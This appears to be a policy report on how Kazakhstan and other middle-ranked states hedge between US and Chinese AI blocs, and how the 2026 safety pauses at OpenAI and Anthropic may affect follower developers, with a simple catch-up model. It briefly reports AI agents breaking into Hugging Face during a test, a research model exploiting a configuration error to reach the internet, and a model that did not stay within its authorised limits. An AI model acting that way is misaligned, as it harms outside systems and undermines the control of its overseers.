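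India can therefore meet Washington's demand for exclusivity without giving up much, because it hedges by using several suppliers and does not need to belong to both groupings. It also has a very large market, which American AI companies would be reluctant to lose. Kazakhstan has neither advantage. It hedges by joining both groupings, which is easy to see from their lists of signatories, and its domestic market is small.

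The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a state that chose one side. Breaking with China brought it more chips than Kazakhstan has, but even a state fully aligned with the United States has to keep meeting American conditions.

### Whether hedging can last

Hedging works best when both leaders want a state on their side, its assets are hard to replace, and neither leader demands exclusivity.

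The United States and China both still want Kazakhstan on their side. The United States promoted it as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia, and needs sources of minerals outside China, which has restricted mineral exports during the trade war. At the AI conference in Shanghai in July, Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. RUSI points out that officials settle such arrangements in advance. China gave up almost nothing by making them, but they suggest that it values Kazakhstan's support.

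Kazakhstan's assets are less secure. Its minerals are valuable, but they are of little use to chipmakers until they are mined and refined, and Kazakhstan is still looking for investors to build that industry. Pax Silica also includes other large mining countries, such as Australia and Chile. Many countries can offer electricity for data centres, and several have more to spare than Kazakhstan. Without Kazakhstan as a partner, Washington would lose a promising future supplier, but nothing comparable to ASML's machines or South Korea's memory chips.

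Only the United States now demands exclusivity. China's embassy in Washington has called for the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and Beijing has not publicly asked WAICO's members to leave Pax Silica. The United States has not visibly enforced its demand, and it has a good reason to hesitate, because expelling Kazakhstan would encourage the country to sell more of its minerals to China.

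Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the rivalry gives countries like Kazakhstan bargaining power. In Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), he calls them "swing countries" and says Beijing must court them to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. On this view, the United States and China each make better offers for fear of losing the country to the other. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, agrees that Kazakhstan benefits from both American and Chinese investment, but calls its position "very precarious".

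Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy doubt that states without powerful AI models of their own have much control over their position. They say these states' access to advanced AI depends on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". They were discussing Britain and Germany, but their warning applies even more strongly to Kazakhstan, which is much poorer and has weaker ties to the United States.

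Chan's argument is convincing for things that both the United States and China can provide, such as investment, satellite internet and diplomatic attention, but less so for advanced chips. Chinese companies cannot yet match Nvidia's best processors, so Kazakhstan cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers. If Washington made Kazakhstan choose between Data Center Valley's chips and an active role in WAICO, the chips would probably be worth more to its AI plans. But leaving WAICO would offend China and Russia, its two most powerful neighbours. Kazakhstan would probably compromise by taking a quieter role in the organisation, if Washington accepted that.

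Other states are using both American and Chinese technology without joining both groupings. Humain, the Saudi AI company, has a deal for Nvidia chips and in September launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies expects Japan to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications" despite its close alignment with the United States. This kind of hedging is harder for Washington to stop because companies often make the choice and the models are free to download.

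Indonesia is a WAICO member with large nickel and copper resources. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, says the country should be able to belong to both groupings and "choose the best system".

Singapore may be a better test of Washington's demand for exclusivity than Kazakhstan. It belongs to Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration and says it is considering joining WAICO. It is also a closer technology partner of the United States than Kazakhstan is, and Anthropic is opening an office there. If Singapore joined WAICO and kept its place in Pax Silica, other members would have little reason to take the demand seriously. If it stayed out, it would be harder to tell why, because Singapore also needs American approval for the chips its local companies want to buy.

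## Slowdowns at the leading laboratories and their effect on other developers

Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have taken very different positions between Washington and Beijing, but in September 2026 all three signed a call for tighter control of frontier models. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused part of their work over safety and security. The pauses were short and voluntary, and by early December no government had turned them into a binding slowdown. They matter to every country that buys, adapts or builds AI models, because slowdowns at the leading laboratories could either hold other developers back or let them catch up.

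### What the laboratories stopped and restarted

In July 2026, during a test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

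OpenAI paused work again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered training and most other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, at most eleven days after the pause began, with internet access blocked. Earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

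Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Unlike a pause in training, shelving a release leaves the company with a finished model that it can keep studying and using, while customers and rivals have to wait for it.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise included a slower timetable.

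The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not about its pace. In late September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let the two governments compare how they test models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

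These steps could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but they leave both countries free to train models as fast as they like. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed and would not allow "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

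### What other governments did

Governments other than those of the United States and China responded to the security incidents and to the companies' own warnings, but there is little public record of them responding to the pauses themselves. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said such warnings had prompted the call he launched with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, on 21 September, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

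*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

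The call does not ask anyone to slow or stop research (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). It is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong similarly wrote a day later that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to asking for a slowdown that week when he called for "responsible pacing".

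President Macron convened governments and companies online on 9 November, and they agreed on a text published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reported that Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

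A commitment to install a brake does not settle who decides to use it, or when. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The developers also promised to comply with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The most important of those authorities for OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so much of their promise depends on the US government, which did not make it.

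| State or body | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, the Netherlands | Signed | Signed |
| Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
| Britain, France, Japan | Not listed | Signed |
| Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea | Not listed | Not listed |

A state may not have signed simply because nobody invited it or because it had no time to approve the text. South Korea is spending heavily to catch up with the best models, which could make it wary of new controls, but France and Japan also fund their own developers, and both signed in November.

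Britain's warnings about AI went further than most. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, quoting a letter from AISI, the government's testing institute. The institute stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also wrote that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work for much stronger systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

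Burnham wants the "Manchester compact", the agreement he is seeking at the November 2027 G20 summit, to cover human control, transparency and independent verification. He concedes that the world cannot wait until the summit to act.

### Members, inspectors and hosts

A state other than the United States or China could join a slowdown agreement, supply inspectors or open the data centres on its territory to checks, though none of these roles exists yet.

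Which countries take part would depend on the forum. Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he told Politico that he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up because they are more focused. That would exclude many of his supporters, since Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and Norway itself belong to neither group. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but the G7 excludes China, so a slowdown agreement there would bind only one of the two leading countries.

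Britain has the strongest claim to a role as inspector. Its institute, AISI, has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Paris declaration also gives a role to an international network of testing bodies, which could make results from different countries comparable. But inspectors need access, and in September Anthropic left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1. An agreement would have to guarantee access that no developer or government could withdraw during a dispute. Beijing might also object to inspectors from a close American ally, so the role could suit a country that deals with both sides, such as Singapore.

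The role of countries that host data centres would matter most under a strict agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would put clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that others could monitor, and would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Every government with a sizeable data centre would have to take part, because a laboratory could otherwise move its training to a country that had not joined.

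This need for cooperation would give the UAE and Malaysia some bargaining power, but the limits would also apply to national projects. Training the UAE's Falcon 180B in 2023 took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. The chips that South Korea lends each of its teams could perform 14 times the limit in six months. A state that had just paid for a national model would have to give up building a successor, so a strict agreement is harder for South Korea to accept than for a country that only buys AI.

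Some critics want governments to act without waiting for a treaty. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous research and close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also calls for immediate government action. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, argues that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies would carry on in the meantime. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

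The European Union can influence companies by restricting access to its market, and it does not need Washington's consent to do so. But by excluding a company, Europeans would impose something like the June suspension on themselves. A company might also leave a smaller market rather than slow its training, so exclusion would work better if several large buyers acted together.

### Why followers might slow down or catch up

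A slowdown at the leading laboratories may also slow other developers because, as ChinaTalk points out, followers learn from the leaders' models and methods. Many also use the leaders' models as tools, for example to write the software that trains their own. If AISI is right that AI is increasingly helping to build AI, followers will depend more on these tools, and a delay to an American coding model will also delay developers in Paris or Seoul.

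A long pause at a leading laboratory could drive researchers, investors and customers to developers that are still improving, but those developers may not be in middle-ranked states. If OpenAI alone stops, Anthropic and Google are better placed than France's Mistral to take its customers. Investors might instead conclude that AI has become a worse business everywhere and put less money into all of these companies.

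The 2026 pauses are a poor test of either prediction because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only parts of their work, for weeks at most, and kept releasing models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 four days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Few engineers or investors would move themselves or their funds to another country because of an eleven-day pause.

Other developers also kept releasing models. DeepSeek released a test version of a new model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Xiaomi released open models around 22 September, during the second pause. Both companies must have done most of the training earlier, so the timing does not show that the pauses helped them. Tighter safeguards against distillation may explain the delay to Z.ai's flagship, so the delay is not clear evidence that the pauses affected Z.ai. There is no public report of a French, Korean or Japanese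 developer speeding up or delaying a model because of the pauses.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. It had earlier found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months after 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months agrees with that average. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the four-month figure is probably lower because it covers a more recent period.

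American officials have also given estimates, though less careful ones. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said at a conference that China was perhaps three to six months behind. A White House official later explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks's estimate had no published method and is now well over a year old.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. If OpenAI does not release a finished model, a follower can appear to be catching up when the gap is actually growing.

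Another measure of catching up is how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls, which researchers call catch-up algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated a 16- to 60-fold reduction each year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and counting later training as well as the initial run.

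The difference between these estimates matters a great deal for a country with limited chips. The processors South Korea lends each team could perform about a seventh of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six months. Before a team could use them to match a model that had needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would wait nearly two years by the slower estimate and six to nine months by the faster ones. None of the estimates shows how much of the saving in computation came from the followers' own ideas and how much from the leaders', and only the savings from the followers' ideas would continue if the leaders stopped.

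### A simple model of a leader and a follower

The following calculation uses assumed numbers to illustrate why that division matters, and is not a forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year. At that rate, a lag of four months equals a gap of 5 points.

Suppose the follower gains *a* + *kD* points a year, where *a* is the progress it makes by itself, *D* is its gap to the leader, and *k* is the rate at which it turns that gap into progress by copying. If the gap stays at 5 points, the follower is gaining 15 points a year, the same as the leader, so *a* + 5*k* = 15. Assuming *a* is 6, *k* must be 1.8, and the follower gets 6 points a year from its own work and 9 from copying.

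Now let the leader stop completely. The gap at first closes at 15 points a year, but as it shrinks there is less to copy, and the rate falls towards 6. Adding up the time taken over the whole gap gives

(1/*k*) ln(1 + *kD*/*a*) = (1/1.8) ln(2.5) ≈ 0.51 years,

or about six months. The follower then passes the leader but gains only 6 points a year, because it has nobody left to copy.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumed value of *a*, even though every row below fits the same four-month lag.

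| Own progress *a* | Copying rate *k* | Time to draw level after the leader stops | Follower's gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Never | 4.8 points |
| 6 | 1.8 | 6.1 months | 7.9 points |
| 12 | 0.6 | 4.5 months | 12.5 points |
| 15 | 0 | 4 months | 15 points |

A follower that makes no progress of its own keeps getting closer to the leader but never passes it. A follower that copies nothing passes the leader after four months, and the pause doesn't affect its progress. In the second row, the follower ends the year about 3 points ahead of the leader, so judging by the ranking alone it would seem to have gained from the pause, but it is about 7 points below where it would have been without one.

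A partial slowdown has a similar effect. If the leader halves its pace to 7.5 points a year, the follower's rate also falls towards 7.5, and the gap shrinks towards 0.8 points, a lag of less than six weeks at the new pace. After one year the follower has gained 11 points instead of 15, and the gap between them has fallen from 5 points to 1.5.

A slowdown at the leading laboratories would change the best strategy for many governments. Winter-Levy and his co-authors point out that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked, because huge amounts of computing power may increase both. In the calculation, a slowdown reduces both, which would move the world from their Chokepoint World scenario towards Adopt for Advantage, where using AI well matters most.

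Withholding finished models has a different result from stopping training, because the follower can copy only what it can use, study or read about. Suppose the leader starts 5 points ahead and keeps improving at 15 points a year, but releases nothing for six months. The follower matches the best released model at about the end of that time, but the true gap has grown to 7.6 points because of the leader's unreleased progress. Customers abroad would see two equal models, although the leader's government might have access to a much stronger one.

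The calculation also suggests why nobody could have seen the effect of OpenAI's September pause by December. Even if the whole frontier had stopped for eleven days, the leader would have lost less than half a point. The follower would eventually lose the same amount, but would take nearly five months to lose the first half of it. The irregular timing of model releases would hide an effect that small.

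### What the two numbers stand for

The number *a* covers everything a developer could do without access to the leader's work: its researchers' ideas, its chips, its data and the money to use them. The number *k* covers distillation, published methods, engineers hired from the leader, and tools that improve as the leader does. The distinction is not sharp, since a Korean team that uses an American coding model to test an original idea is relying on both.

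A steady lag provides only one equation, which is not enough to determine both *a* and *k*. Estimating them separately requires a change in the leader's pace. Epoch AI estimates that such a change occurred in April 2024, when the best scores began to rise about 90% faster. With *a* at 6 and *k* at 1.8 throughout, the lag should have grown from less than two months to four months. But Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) put the best open models five to 22 months behind on various tests. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lag seems to have shrunk instead of growing. Followers must therefore have become better at copying, at making their own progress, or both, so treating *a* and *k* as constant is too simple.

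Both numbers could also change during a pause. Tighter safeguards against distillation would lower *k*, while talent and capital diverted from the leader would raise *a*. To end the first year no worse off than if the leader had never stopped, the follower would have to increase its own progress from 6 points a year to about 14. It could therefore gain some talent and capital from the leader and still suffer a large net loss.

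The starting lag also matters. If it is seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, instead of four, and *a* is still 6, the follower needs nearly eleven months to catch up instead of six. A pause of three or four months would then end long before the follower caught up.

### Developers in middle-ranked states

The four-month lag describes the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Most developers in middle-ranked states, including Mistral, are further behind. A developer a year behind trails the leader by 15 points. If its own progress is 2 points a year, the same formula gives about 28 months to catch up after the leader stops. Both inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a pause of a few months would do little for such a developer if it had only the leader to copy.

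A developer in a middle-ranked state would also have Chinese models to copy, but those draw partly on American ones. Like limits on distillation, a slowdown at the Californian laboratories could therefore affect such a developer twice, first directly and then through weaker or later Chinese releases. The second effect would be delayed because Chinese developers would still be learning from existing American models.

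In some ways these developers are better placed than Chinese ones. Most can buy Nvidia's chips with fewer restrictions and use American coding tools openly, which may raise both *a* and *k*. They might also attract researchers who wanted to leave a paused American laboratory but were unwilling or unable to work in China. However, those researchers would need computing power, and a South Korean team using state-funded chips or a European one waiting for a gigafactory could not offer them clusters comparable to those they had left. Developers who obey the terms of use of American models also cannot train on those models' answers, which lowers their *k*.

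In the case shown in the second row of the table, a ministry or hospital that only adapts open models could download one as good as the leader's last model about six months after the leader stopped, even if its country had no developer of its own. After that, the models available to it would improve by 6 points a year instead of 15, and only as long as developers kept publishing their weights.
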